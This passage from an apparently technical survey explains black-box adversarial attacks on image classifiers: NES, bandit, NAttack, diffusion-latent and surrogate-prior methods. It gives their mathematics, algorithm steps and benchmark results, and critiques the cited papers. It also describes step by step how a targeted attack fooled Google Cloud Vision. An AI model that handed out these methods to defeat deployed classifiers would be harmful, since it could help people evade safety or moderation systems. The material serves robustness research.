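Restricting the search can put every adversarial example out of reach. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) provides a way to state this. For a subspace $S$ of the possible perturbations, let $r_S^*$ be the shortest perturbation in $S$ that changes the label:

$$r_S^* = \arg\min_{r \in S} \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that the label of } x + r \text{ differs from that of } x$$

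If $\|r_S^*\|_2$ is greater than the bound $\epsilon$, an attack restricted to $S$ cannot succeed, however many queries it makes. Removing dimensions from $S$ cannot shorten $r_S^*$, since the larger space already contains every perturbation in the smaller one.

*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) gives a rule for how fast this happens. In its experiments, success depended on $\epsilon\sqrt{d'/d}$ for an L2 bound and on $\epsilon\, d'/d$ for an L-infinity bound. An attack restricted to a quarter of the dimensions would therefore need twice the L2 bound, or four times the L-infinity bound, to succeed as often. If the rule carries over to a 32 × 32 × 3 grid on Inception-v3, an L2 bound of 5 on the grid is equivalent to about 0.53 in the full space. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed a mean of 0.373 for untargeted errors, so the small grid should usually suffice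 at this bound. It is less likely to suffice for a targeted attack or a tighter bound.

AutoZOOM sets no perturbation bound, so a poor search space tends to produce a larger perturbation instead of a failed attack. When Tu and colleagues later applied a distortion limit to the successful MNIST attacks, between 2% and 4% never met it, whichever estimator and decoder they used. The shared search space could be the cause, but some digits may just be hard to attack. They reported query counts but no distortions for the full-size MNIST runs, which leaves both explanations open.

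### Searching in a generator's latent space

A latent diffusion model, a modern type of image generator, has a far more capable decoder than AutoZOOM's. It works on a compressed version of a picture, called a latent. It starts from noise, removes it in steps and decodes the result into pixels. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran six score-based attacks inside this process, using Stable Diffusion 2.0.

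The method first encodes the photograph and runs the last five denoising steps backwards, which gives a partly noisy latent. A score-based attack then changes this latent, guided by the classifier's scores on decoded images. The denoising model removes some noise and the attack changes the latent again, for six rounds in total. Each round allows 60 or 120 queries, so the maximum is 360 or 720 per photograph.

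The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and eleven classifiers, which averaged 89.4% accuracy without an attack. The attacks were untargeted. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Attack | What it changes in a trial | Accuracy, 360 queries | Accuracy, 720 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOsignSGD | All values, along a random direction | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| SignHunter | All values, with signs flipped in blocks | 22.5% | 14.3% |
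| Natural evolution strategies | All values, along a random direction | 24.2% | 12.6% |
| Bandit attack | All values, around a running gradient estimate | 26.6% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | One square window | 37.7% | 24.1% |
| SimBA | One value | 79.6% | 70.8% |

The attacks that change the whole latent in every trial did best. SimBA changes one value at a time, so it can alter only a small part of the latent in a few hundred queries. Square Attack came fifth, but it might do better with different settings, because all the attacks used settings from a benchmark of pixel-space attacks.

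The attack can also steer the diffusion model's denoising toward the class the classifier currently ranks second, which takes one extra query per step. At the stronger of the two settings tested, this lowered accuracy under ZOsignSGD with the larger budget to 6.1%, but it made the images look less natural by the standard measure of image quality.

These attacks change each value of the latent by at most 0.1 per round, but they put no norm bound on the difference between the final image and the original. With 360 queries, ZOsignSGD's images had a mean peak signal-to-noise ratio of 23.25 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.07 per pixel value. The usual L-infinity bound allows a change of at most 0.05 per value. At the 224 × 224 resolution of the measurement, the L2 norm of the difference would be about 27, more than five times the usual bound. Much of this difference probably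 comes from passing the photograph through the generator rather than from the attack, since SimBA's attack was weak and its images scored only slightly better, at 24.48 decibels.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues aim for images that look natural, and a pixel bound may be the wrong measure of that. But without one, their 360 queries are not comparable with the query count of a norm-bounded attack. On four classifiers trained on adversarial examples, ZOsignSGD reduced mean accuracy from 83.2% to 9.6% with 720 queries, but for the same reason, the 9.6% does not measure robust accuracy within a perturbation bound.

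A latent search can still stay within such a bound. AdvFlow, a 2020 attack, runs natural evolution strategies in the latent space of a normalizing flow, a generator that maps each latent to an image in a single pass. AdvFlow then projects the image back to within the permitted distance from the original.

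## Natural evolution strategies and Google Cloud Vision

AutoZOOM starts by measuring one slope per step on a small grid of values. The 2018 attack by Ilyas and colleagues searches the full-size image and measures 25 slopes per step, each along a random direction. They took their gradient estimator from natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of methods for optimizing a function whose gradient is unavailable. NES tries random samples around its current best guess and moves the guess toward the samples that score well.

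### The gradient of an averaged loss

In the attack, the samples are copies of the current image $x$ with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every value. NES minimizes the average loss over all such copies instead of the loss at $x$ itself:

$$J(x) = \int L(z)\,\pi(z \mid x)\,dz$$

Here $z$ is a noisy copy and $\pi(z \mid x)$ is the probability density of drawing it. The attacker can't differentiate $L$, but $J$ depends on $x$ only through $\pi$, which the attacker chose. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$,

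$$\nabla J(x) = \int L(z)\,\pi(z \mid x)\,\nabla_x \log \pi(z \mid x)\,dz$$

For normal noise, $\log \pi$ is $-\|z - x\|_2^2 / 2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, so its gradient is $(z - x)/\sigma^2$. If we write the copy as $z = x + \sigma u$, where the entries of $u$ are independent draws with mean 0 and variance 1, this gradient is $u/\sigma$, and

$$\nabla J(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(x + \sigma u)\,u\big]$$

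The right-hand side contains only loss values. The attacker estimates it by querying the classifier on a batch of noisy copies of the image, multiplying each loss by its noise vector and averaging. For a smooth loss and a small $\sigma$, the result approximates the gradient that a white-box attacker would compute.

The word "natural" refers to a step that this attack leaves out. The method in *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the sampling distribution responds to its parameters. When the noise has a fixed $\sigma$, that matrix is the identity divided by $\sigma^2$, so the correction would rescale the gradient without changing its direction.

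### Opposite pairs

With independent samples, the formula is correct on average but almost useless in practice. Suppose the loss at $x$ is 0.500, the gradient has length 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.001. A copy of $x$ shifted along a noise vector with slope −0.3 has a loss of 0.4997, so that vector gets a weight of 0.4997/0.001 = 499.7. A noise vector with slope 0.2 gets a weight of 500.2. Because the weights are nearly equal, the average is roughly 500 times the mean of the noise vectors, which contains no information about the classifier.

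Ilyas and colleagues therefore query every direction both ways, following *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017). With $m$ pairs, the estimate is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2m\sigma} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \big[L(x + \sigma u_j) - L(x - \sigma u_j)\big]\, u_j$$

The shared 0.500 cancels, and the first direction gets a weight of (0.4997 − 0.5003)/0.002 = −0.3, which is its slope. In this example, independent samples would need about 125,000 times as many queries to reach the same accuracy.

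Subtracting the loss at the unmodified image, as AutoZOOM does, would also remove the constant, and 50 queries would then cover 49 directions instead of 25. But pairs also cancel the curvature error that is the same on both sides of $x$. This error can be larger than one would expect from $\sigma = 0.001$, because noise on 268,203 values adds up to an L2 distance of about 0.52. That is more than the average perturbation the Carlini–Wagner attack uses to cause an untargeted error on Inception-v3.

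### How closely the estimate follows the gradient

Let $g$ be the true gradient and suppose the attacker measures the slopes along $k$ random directions exactly. The estimate is then

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} (g \cdot u_j)\, u_j$$

The cosine similarity between $\hat{g}$ and $g$ is $\hat{g} \cdot g$ divided by the product of their lengths. The numerator is the average of the squared slopes $(g \cdot u_j)^2$. Each squared slope has expected value $\|g\|_2^2$, so the numerator does too.

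For the length of $\hat{g}$, note that each $u_j$ has $d$ entries of variance 1, so its squared length is about $d$. Each term in the sum therefore has a squared length of about $d\,\|g\|_2^2$. *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) derives this value for a single direction. Random directions in a space this large are nearly perpendicular, so the squared lengths of the $k$ terms simply add up. After division by $k^2$,

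$$\|\hat{g}\|_2^2 \approx \frac{d}{k}\,\|g\|_2^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \cos(\hat{g}, g) \approx \frac{\|g\|_2^2}{\|g\|_2 \cdot \sqrt{d/k}\,\|g\|_2} = \sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}$$

The approximation holds when $k$ is much smaller than $d$. For 25 pairs and 268,203 dimensions, the similarity is 0.0097. Raising it to 0.1 would take about 2,700 pairs per step. *QEBA* gives the same square root, multiplied by a constant, for a label-only attack. Its similarity is about 0.02 for 100 directions in 150,528 dimensions.

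Ilyas and colleagues also give a bound implying that the estimate is about as long as the gradient. The bound holds for the list of measured slopes, suitably scaled, but not for the image-sized vector that the attack builds from them, which is about 100 times too long by the formula above. This error doesn't affect the attack, which uses only the signs of the vector's entries. *Prior Convictions* later showed that NES is close to optimal for an attacker with no prior information about the gradient.

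### The attack on Inception-v3

Each step of the attack has four parts:

1. Draw 25 noise vectors and query the image with $\sigma = 0.001$ times each vector added and subtracted, for 50 queries in total.
2. Combine the 25 slopes into $\hat{g}$.
3. Move every value in the image by 0.01, in the direction that $\hat{g}$ indicates will lower the loss.
4. Bring any value that is now more than 0.05 from the original back to the edge of the bound.

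This is PGD with an estimate in place of the gradient. A cosine similarity of 0.01 is enough to make progress because the signed step changes all 268,203 values at once. If the entries of the gradient are roughly normally distributed, about 50.3% of the signs are right, or some 1,600 more right than wrong. The other changes largely cancel out, and the loss falls by about 1% of what exact signs would achieve. The median of 11,550 queries allows 231 steps, which together equal a little over two exact steps, ignoring the progress lost when the attack clips values to the bound.

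Ilyas and colleagues also mention momentum, which blends successive estimates much as ADAM does in AutoZOOM.

The 99.2% success rate comes from 1,000 ImageNet photographs attacked with the same settings. An earlier version of the paper, *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), reports the same success rate with a mean of 24,780 queries. That is more than twice the median reported in the later version, so a minority of images must have needed far more queries than the rest. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 99.6% of images with a mean of 4,910 queries. Inception-v3 takes 87 times as many input values as the CIFAR-10 network, but attacking it took only about five times as many queries on average.

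Ilyas and colleagues estimated that their NES attack needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than ZOO and similar attacks. They did not compare it with ZOO directly, because ZOO minimizes the L2 size of the perturbation while their attack bounds its L-infinity size. Tu and colleagues later measured 2.2 million queries for ZOO, about 90 times the NES mean, which supports the lower end of the estimate.

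The attack needs many more queries when the image must still fool the classifier after being transformed. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on ten photographs, using random rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. They used NES to raise the target's log probability averaged over rotations, and doubled the perturbation bound to 0.1. The resulting images fooled Inception-v3 in 95.7% of rotations, but each took 3.78 million queries on average.

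### Starting from a picture of the target

The targeted attack needs the target's score at every step. If a service returns only its top ten labels and the target is not among them, the attacker cannot tell how a small change to the photograph affects that score. Ilyas and colleagues call this the partial-information setting. Their attack for it starts from an image of the target class and gradually moves it toward the original photograph, keeping the target among the returned labels.

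The attack begins with a photograph of the target class, so the target is already among the returned labels. It clips every pixel value to within 0.5 of the corresponding value in the original photograph. In each round, it takes an NES step to raise the target's score and tightens the bound by 0.001, which pulls the picture toward the original.

If a step would push the target off the list of labels, the attack halves the step and tries again. If even very small steps fail, it cancels the step, loosens the bound slightly, and from then on tightens it by half as much each time. The attack ends when the bound has fallen to 0.05 and the target is the top class.

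At 0.001 per round, the bound takes at least 450 rounds to shrink from 0.5 to 0.05, which requires at least 22,500 queries for the gradient estimates alone. Hiding most of the scores made the attack on this network take about four times as many queries, but rarely prevented it. With only the top class and its score visible, the attack succeeded on 93.6% of 1,000 photographs, and its median of 49,624 queries was 4.3 times the median with all the scores. In the 2017 version of the test, the attacker saw the top ten scores. The reported success rate was 95.5%, and the mean of 104,342 queries was 4.2 times the mean with all the scores.

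### Skiers labelled "dog"

Google Cloud Vision was a harder target than Inception-v3. It did not return most of its scores, Google had not published the list of its thousands of labels, and the number of labels returned varied from image to image.

Ilyas and colleagues took a photograph of skiers that Google Cloud Vision labelled "skiing" and "ski", and chose "dog" as the target label. Because "dog" did not appear in the service's output for that photograph, they started from a photograph of a dog and ran the partial-information attack with a bound of 0.1. The final image looks like the skiers, but the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%, followed by "dog like mammal" at 87% and "snow" at 84%. None of the nine labels displayed referred to skiing.

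*Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017), a post by the authors' student research group, LabSix, describes this attack as the first targeted attack on a commercial classifier in the partial-information setting. The qualification is needed because other researchers had already made targeted attacks on Clarifai with images built on substitute networks. Those attacks needed no queries to Clarifai, but only 18% of the images worked.

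In an untargeted attack on a photograph of guns, Ilyas and colleagues used the highest score among all gun-related labels as the loss, so that a switch from "rifle" to "firearm" would not count as a success. Morris (2017) reports in *How Google AI Was Tricked Into Thinking This Photo of Machine Guns* that Google Cloud Vision then classified the photograph as a helicopter. Morris compares the method to guessing a password by brute force, but the attack depends on scores that indicate how close each attempt came, which someone guessing a password doesn't get.

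These demonstrations showed that the attack could work on a live service, but not how often or how efficiently. Ilyas and colleagues show one photograph for each goal, at twice the bound of their ImageNet tests, and report no query counts for the service. Morris adds that the attack alters a digital file, while a self-driving car relies on richer data that is harder to manipulate. Logan Engstrom, one of the four authors, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Hacked Dog Pics Can Play Tricks on Computer Vision AI* that there had been no notable incidents so far.

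### NAttack: learning a distribution

NES averages the loss over noise to estimate a gradient. *NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) minimizes the averaged loss itself. The attack learns the centre $\mu$ of a normal distribution whose samples are likely to be adversarial, then draws samples until one fools the classifier.

At each step, NAttack draws 300 vectors around $\mu$ with a standard deviation of 0.1. For ImageNet, these are 32 × 32 × 3 grids, which the attack enlarges by interpolation. It maps the values to the range from 0 to 1 and clips the difference from the original photograph to the perturbation bound before querying the classifier. (The NES attack clips after its step, so its noisy copies can lie outside the bound.) NAttack then subtracts the mean of the 300 losses from each loss, divides by their standard deviation, and uses the results as weights on the noise vectors to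 update $\mu$. Subtracting the mean removes the large constant that NES removes with opposite pairs. The limit of 600 steps allows 180,000 queries.

Li, Li and colleagues compared the two attacks on networks with and without defences. The table gives untargeted success rates for some of them.

| Defence | Images | L-infinity bound | NES | NAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Inception-v3) | ImageNet | 0.031 | 100% | 100% |
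| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 40.3% | 47.9% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 42.3% | 91.2% |
| Random changes to the input | ImageNet | 0.031 | 45.9% | 96.5% |
| Pixel deflection | ImageNet | 0.015 | 8.5% | 100% |

Adversarial training trains the network on adversarial examples. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a string of binary digits, and pixel deflection swaps randomly chosen pixels for nearby ones. Both make the loss jumpy or noisy. Li, Li and colleagues suggest that NES does badly on some networks because slopes measured on an uneven loss are unreliable. The table fits this explanation, since the gap is small or absent where the network has no defence or adversarial training alone.

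Li, Li and colleagues also added NAttack's features to the NES attack one at a time on the network with thermometer encoding and adversarial training. Clipping before the query raised success from 42.3% to 54.7%, changing how the attack represents the image raised it to 83.3%, and standardizing the losses raised it to 90.9%. The comparison somewhat favours NAttack. They tuned the main settings of the NES attack, but they describe further tuning only for NAttack, where they adjusted the step size and the number of samples for images that the standard settings failed to break.

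### Zeroth-order natural gradient descent

In *Towards Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversary with Zeroth-Order Natural Gradient Descent*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) reintroduced the Fisher information matrix, but computed it for the classifier's output rather than the sampling noise. The corrected gradient gives the direction of steepest descent when the attacker measures step size by the change in the classifier's probabilities rather than in the pixels.

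The full matrix for Inception-v3 would have 72 billion entries. Zhao and colleagues approximate it from a single vector $s$, the estimated gradient of the true class's log probability. The queries that the attacker makes to estimate the loss gradient $g$ already return this probability, so $s$ costs nothing extra. They add a small constant $\gamma = 0.01$ along the diagonal to make the matrix invertible:

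$$F = s s^\top + \gamma I \qquad\qquad F^{-1} g = \frac{1}{\gamma}\left(g - \frac{s \cdot g}{\|s\|_2^2 + \gamma}\, s\right)$$

The second formula needs only vectors the size of the image. It removes most of $g$'s component along $s$ when $\|s\|_2^2$ is much larger than $\gamma$, and barely changes $g$'s direction when $\|s\|_2^2$ is much smaller.

In untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, this method succeeded on 97% with a mean of 582 queries, compared with 94.6% and 1,325 for NES. These counts are low partly because the L-infinity bound was 0.2, four times the usual one. The two attacks also differ in how they sample directions and take steps, so the correction may not explain the whole gap. In a test with exact gradients, which avoids the difference in sampling, both methods used a bound of 0.05, and the corrected method needed 2.2 gradient evaluations per image while PGD needed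 5.6. This ratio is similar to the one with estimated gradients, which suggests that the correction accounts for much of the saving.

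## The bandit attack and gradient priors

The NES attack estimates the gradient from a batch of measured slopes, takes one step and discards the estimate. Two of its creators, Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, wrote *Prior Convictions* with Aleksander Mądry. They argue that no attacker can do much better using only these measurements, and that reducing the number of queries further requires knowing something about the gradient before measuring it. They call this knowledge a gradient prior, and their bandit attack uses two.

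### How many signs must be right

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry first tested how accurate a gradient needs to be. They used exact gradients and a single step, which moved every value in the image by 0.05 up or down. On each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they gave a randomly chosen share of the values the correct sign and the rest a random one. With 20% set correctly, the classifier got more than 60% of the photographs wrong. (The count covers all errors after the step, so it may include photographs that the classifier already got wrong.)

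Half of the random signs are right by chance, so about 60% of all signs were right in that test. NES with 25 pairs gets about 50.3% right. If the gradient's entries are roughly normally distributed, getting 60% right requires a cosine similarity of about 0.31. By the square-root formula, NES would have to measure more than 25,000 directions to reach that. An attack can work with a rough gradient, but estimating even a rough one from scratch takes many queries.

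### Gradient estimation as regression

Each measured slope is one linear equation about the gradient $g$. If the attacker measures $k$ slopes $y_1, \dots, y_k$ and stacks the directions as the rows of a matrix $A$, then

$$A g = y$$

This is a regression problem with $k$ equations and $d$ unknowns. When $k$ is smaller than $d$, infinitely many vectors fit the measurements. Minimum-norm least squares picks the shortest:

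$$\hat{g}_{\text{LSQ}} = A^\top (A A^\top)^{-1} y$$

In an image with only two values, the true gradient might be (0.5, 0.1). If the attacker measures the slope along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the result is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.38. The shortest vector consistent with this measurement is 0.38 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.228, 0.304), which is the projection of the true gradient onto the measured direction. Its cosine similarity with the true gradient is 0.75.

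NES leaves out the matrix in the middle and computes $A^\top y$, up to a constant. The entries of $AA^\top$ are the inner products of the directions. If the directions have length 1, the diagonal entries are 1, and the others are typically around 0.002 in 300,000 dimensions, because the directions are nearly perpendicular. $AA^\top$ is therefore close to the identity, and leaving out the middle matrix changes little.

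*Prior Convictions* states this as a theorem. With high probability, the inner products of the two estimates with $g$ differ by at most a constant times $\sqrt{(k/d)\log^3(k/p)}\,\|g\|_2^2$, where $p$ is the allowed chance of failure. For 100 queries and 300,000 dimensions, the paper gives this bound as $1.25\,\|g\|_2^2$. That is uninformative, because the least-squares estimate is a projection of $g$ and so the difference can never exceed $\|g\|_2^2$. The bound is loose because one step of the proof multiplies by $d$ instead of $k$, the number of terms in the sum. The conclusion is still right, because standard results on random matrices put the eigenvalues of $AA^\top$ within about 4% of 1 for these numbers, so the two inner products also differ by no more than about 4%.

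The paper's claim that least squares is optimal rests on two results. With as many measurements as unknowns and normally distributed noise, least squares has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimator. With far fewer measurements, it has the lowest variance among estimators that fit the measurements exactly. Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, prove a result closer to what an attacker needs. Of all the directions that can be built from a set of measured slopes, the gradient's projection onto the span of the measured directions has the highest squared cosine similarity with the gradient. For $k$ random directions, this squared similarity averages $k/d$, which NES already achieves.

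Compressive sensing can recover a vector from far fewer measurements than it has entries, but only if most of its entries are close to zero in some known basis. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry looked for such a basis for the gradients of 5,000 photographs. They tried raw pixels, wavelets and principal components, but the gradients were not sparse in any of them.

All of these limits assume that the gradient could point in any direction, but an attacker partway through an attack on a photograph already knows that some directions are more likely than others.

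### What the last step reveals

An attack moves the image slightly at each step, so the gradient should change only slightly too. In NES attacks on 1,000 photographs, the gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, compared with about 0.002 for random vectors of the same dimension. The gradients stayed correlated even when each step had an L2 length of 4, nearly as large as the total perturbation allowed in the later tests.

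The 0.9 describes exact gradients, which the attacker never sees. What the attacker can carry forward is a poor estimate, so the benefit builds up slowly. Meier, Mujika and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Gradient Estimation in Evolutionary Strategies With Past Descent Directions*, worked out how far it goes. In their method, which they designed for training neural networks, each step measures the slope along the previous estimate as well as along $k$ new random directions. If successive gradients have cosine similarity $\alpha$, and the gradient's change from step to step has a random direction, their result implies that the estimate settles at

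$$\cos^2(\hat{g}, g) \approx \frac{k}{d\,(1 - \alpha^2)}$$

provided that this is well below 1. For $\alpha = 0.9$ the right-hand side is 5.3 times $k/d$. With 25 new directions per step on Inception-v3, the cosine similarity would rise from 0.0097 to about 0.022, as if the attacker had measured 5.3 times as many directions. Meier and colleagues concede that the change is not entirely random.

How much the previous estimate helps also depends on the step size. Cheng and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 500 MNIST digits with and without it. Reusing the estimate cut the median number of queries from 777 to 484 at their larger step size, and from 1,596 to 572 at half that size. A step of the ideal length for a smooth loss takes the image close to the lowest point along the old direction, where little slope remains in that direction. Attackers rarely know the ideal length and tend to take shorter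 steps, so the old direction remains useful.

### What neighbouring pixels reveal

Nearby pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours, and *Prior Convictions* finds that the gradient of the classifier's loss also has similar values at nearby pixels. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry divided the gradients for 5,000 photographs into square tiles and replaced each value with the average for its tile and colour channel. They describe the cosine similarity between the tiled and original gradients as relatively high, even for large tiles.

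Let $c$ be the cosine similarity between the true gradient and its tiled version, $d$ the number of input dimensions, and $d'$ the number of tile values. Measuring $k$ random tiled directions gives an estimate whose similarity to the true gradient is about $c\sqrt{k/d'}$, compared with $\sqrt{k/d}$ for untiled directions. Tiling therefore helps when $c$ is greater than $\sqrt{d'/d}$. Tiles 6 pixels wide reduce the 268,203 dimensions to about 7,500, which puts the threshold at one sixth. For a gradient of pure noise, $c$ would be right at the threshold, so any resemblance between the gradient values of neighbouring pixels makes tiling the better choice.

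Restricting the search in this way loses fine detail, as AutoZOOM's small grid does, and Cheng and colleagues object that it prevents convergence to the best solution.

### The algorithm

In a bandit problem, a player chooses an action in each round and learns only the loss from that action. Here the action is a guess $v$ at the gradient, and the loss is lower when $v$ is better aligned with the true gradient. The attacker can't compute this loss directly but can measure it by moving the image slightly along $v$ and reading the scores.

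The version for an L2 bound starts with the original image $x$ and $v = 0$. For a loss $L$ that the attacker wants to lower, each round goes as follows:

1. Take the $v$ carried over from the previous round as the current guess.
2. Compute the next image, $x - h\, v / \|v\|_2$, and bring it back inside the perturbation bound if necessary. In the first round $v$ is zero and the image stays where it is.
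3. Draw a random vector $u$ of length about 1 and form two nearby guesses, $v + \rho u$ and $v - \rho u$. Query $x$, as it was before the move, shifted by a small multiple $\mu$ of each guess.
4. Update the guess:

$$v \leftarrow v + \eta\, \frac{L\big(x + \mu(v + \rho u)\big) - L\big(x + \mu(v - \rho u)\big)}{\mu\rho}\, u$$

5. Continue from the new image unless the classifier now gets it wrong.

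(The pseudocode in the paper is for a loss that the attacker wants to raise, but it has the two losses in step 4 the other way round. Taken literally, it would lower that loss.)

Over such short distances the loss is nearly linear, so $v$ cancels out of the difference and leaves $2\mu\rho$ times the slope along $u$. If the loss is 0.4996 at the first point and 0.5004 at the second, the loss decreases along $u$. The update then subtracts a multiple of $u$ from $v$, and the next image moves a little further along $u$. Each round adds a very noisy estimate of the gradient along one direction to a running total, which becomes more accurate as long as the gradient doesn't change direction too quickly.

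In practice, the bandit attack differs from NES mainly in changing the image more often. The NES attack in this comparison uses 100 queries for each step under an L-infinity bound, so a budget of 10,000 queries allows 100 steps. The bandit attack updates its guess of the gradient with two queries, so the same budget allows 5,000 rounds if checking the label takes no extra queries. According to the first version of *Prior Convictions*, alternating single updates with image steps worked best.

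For an L-infinity bound, the attack uses a multiplicative update that keeps every entry of $v$ between −1 and 1. This update is equivalent to keeping a running total $s_i$ for each entry and setting $v_i = \tanh(s_i)$, which flattens out as the total grows. The image step uses only the sign of each entry, as in PGD.

With tiling, $v$ has one entry per tile and colour channel. The attacker enlarges $v$ to the size of the image for the queries and the image step, then shrinks the update back to tile size.

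### The test on 10,000 photographs

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry compared the attacks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, using Inception-v3 as the classifier and counting any wrong class as a success. They allowed 10,000 queries per photograph and chose every attack's settings by grid search. The published version of *Prior Convictions* gives the perturbation bounds as 0.05 for L-infinity and 5 for L2.

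| Bound | Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries, own successes | Mean queries, images NES fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| L-infinity | Bandit, carried-over vector only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| L-infinity | Bandit, with tiling | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |
| L2 | NES | 34.4% | 2,938 | 2,938 |
| L2 | Bandit, carried-over vector only | 30.4% | 2,690 | 2,421 |
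| L2 | Bandit, with tiling | 15.5% | 1,858 | 999 |

The full bandit attack failed 4.8 times less often than NES under the L-infinity bound and 2.2 times less often under the L2 bound. It used 1.6 times fewer queries per success under both. These query averages understate its advantage, because the bandit attack's successes include hard photographs on which NES failed. On the photographs where NES succeeded, the bandit attack needed 2.5 times fewer queries under L-infinity and 2.9 times fewer under L2.

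The paper's text claims larger gains than its table shows. It describes the attack as six and three times less prone to failure, and 2.5 and five times as efficient on the photographs that NES fooled, but only the 2.5 figure matches the table.

Without tiling, the carried-over vector roughly halved the failures under L-infinity but removed only about an eighth of them under L2. Adding tiling then halved the remaining L2 failures. The table has no row for NES with tiling, so it doesn't show how much tiling would reduce failures without the carried-over vector.

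The results for NES improved between versions of the paper. In the first version, which used 1,000 photographs, NES averaged 3,549 queries under L-infinity and failed on 22.4% of the images, while the full bandit attack averaged 1,180 queries. NES's average has since fallen from 3.0 to 1.6 times the bandit attack's, which has hardly changed. Better settings for NES probably explain most of the drop, which is a reason to distrust large improvements over a lightly tuned baseline.

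### Other networks and settings

The paper also tests two other ImageNet networks, using the settings chosen for Inception-v3. Under L-infinity, the full bandit attack failed less often than NES on both networks, with failure rates of 3.4% against 10.4% on ResNet-50 and 8.4% against 10.5% on VGG16. Under L2 on VGG16, it failed more often than NES, on 17.2% of photographs against 11.6%, so the paper's statement that its attack "consistently outperforms NES" does not hold for this network and bound. The bandit attack's successful runs there averaged 594 queries, less than half the NES average, but on the photographs where NES succeeded it averaged 1,219, almost the same as NES at 1,244. Successful runs alone can't produce both bandit averages, so the second probably includes failed runs.

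On CIFAR-10 with Inception-v3, the full bandit attack failed on 0.6% of images and NES on 22%. This setup favours tiling. The experimenters enlarged the 32 × 32 images to 299 × 299, so each original pixel covered a square about 9 pixels wide, and they used tiles 10 pixels wide. If the attack was applied to the enlarged images, tiling discarded little of the detail in the originals.

The published version of *Prior Convictions* adds a comparison with AutoZOOM at the same L2 limit. The full bandit attack succeeded every time and averaged 2,297 queries, while AutoZOOM with its autoencoder averaged 14,914. This sixfold saving is unreliable because the AutoZOOM figure appears to come from targeted attacks, whereas the bandit attack used its untargeted settings and the paper covers only untargeted attacks. AutoZOOM needed far fewer queries in Tu and colleagues' own untargeted tests, though those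 tests had no distortion limit.

The bandit attack also has more settings to tune than NES: the two step sizes $h$ and $\eta$, the two probe distances $\mu$ and $\rho$, and the tile size. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) varied the probe distances and the tile size on ImageNet and found that the bandit attack's success rate and query count changed more than those of the paper's own method, which has a single setting. Two versions of *Prior Convictions* list different settings for the same L-infinity results, with $\rho$ at 1.0 in one and 0.01 in the other.

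*CorrAttack* (Huang, Huang and Zhang, 2020) keeps the bandit framework but changes the action to a modification of the image. The reward is the resulting fall in the loss, and the attacker uses features describing each modification to predict the reward of those it hasn't tried.

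## Attacks that add a surrogate model's gradient

The bandit attack draws its two priors from its own previous steps and from the smoothness of photographs. A surrogate model, which is another classifier the attacker holds, can provide a more direct prior. The attacker can compute the surrogate's exact gradient at any image without querying the target, and classifiers trained for similar tasks tend to share weaknesses. Chen and colleagues found that surrogates are unreliable on their own when they compared ZOO with surrogate-based attacks, but an attacker can use the target's scores to detect when the surrogate is wrong.

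In *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) introduced the prior-guided random gradient-free (P-RGF) attack. They worked out how much to rely on the surrogate's gradient and how much on measurements from querying the target model.

### Directions that lean towards the surrogate

P-RGF keeps the basic random-direction estimate, with $k$ directions per step, and changes only how the attacker draws the directions. Let $v$ be the surrogate's gradient, scaled to length 1, and let $w_j$ be a random vector of length 1 perpendicular to $v$. The attacker then measures along

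$$u_j = \sqrt{\lambda}\, v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\, w_j$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the share of $u_j$'s squared length that lies along $v$. Every direction is $v$ when $\lambda = 1$ and orthogonal to $v$ when $\lambda = 0$. For directions drawn uniformly from the whole space, the share averages $1/d$.

All $k$ directions share the component along $v$, so it adds up in the average, while the random parts largely cancel. Even a moderate $\lambda$ therefore pulls the estimate strongly towards the surrogate's gradient. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and 50 directions, the estimate has a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with $v$ unless $v$ is hardly better than a random guess. The attacker has then used 50 queries to get roughly the same direction that the surrogate gave without any.

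### Measuring how good the surrogate is

The right weight depends on $\alpha$, the cosine similarity between $v$ and the target's true gradient $g$:

$$\alpha = \frac{v \cdot g}{\|g\|_2}$$

The numerator is the slope along $v$, which a finite difference gives with one extra query. For the denominator, the attacker measures slopes along $S$ random directions $r_1, \dots, r_S$ of length 1. The squared slope along such a direction averages $\|g\|_2^2/d$, so

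$$\|g\|_2 \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} (r_s \cdot g)^2}$$

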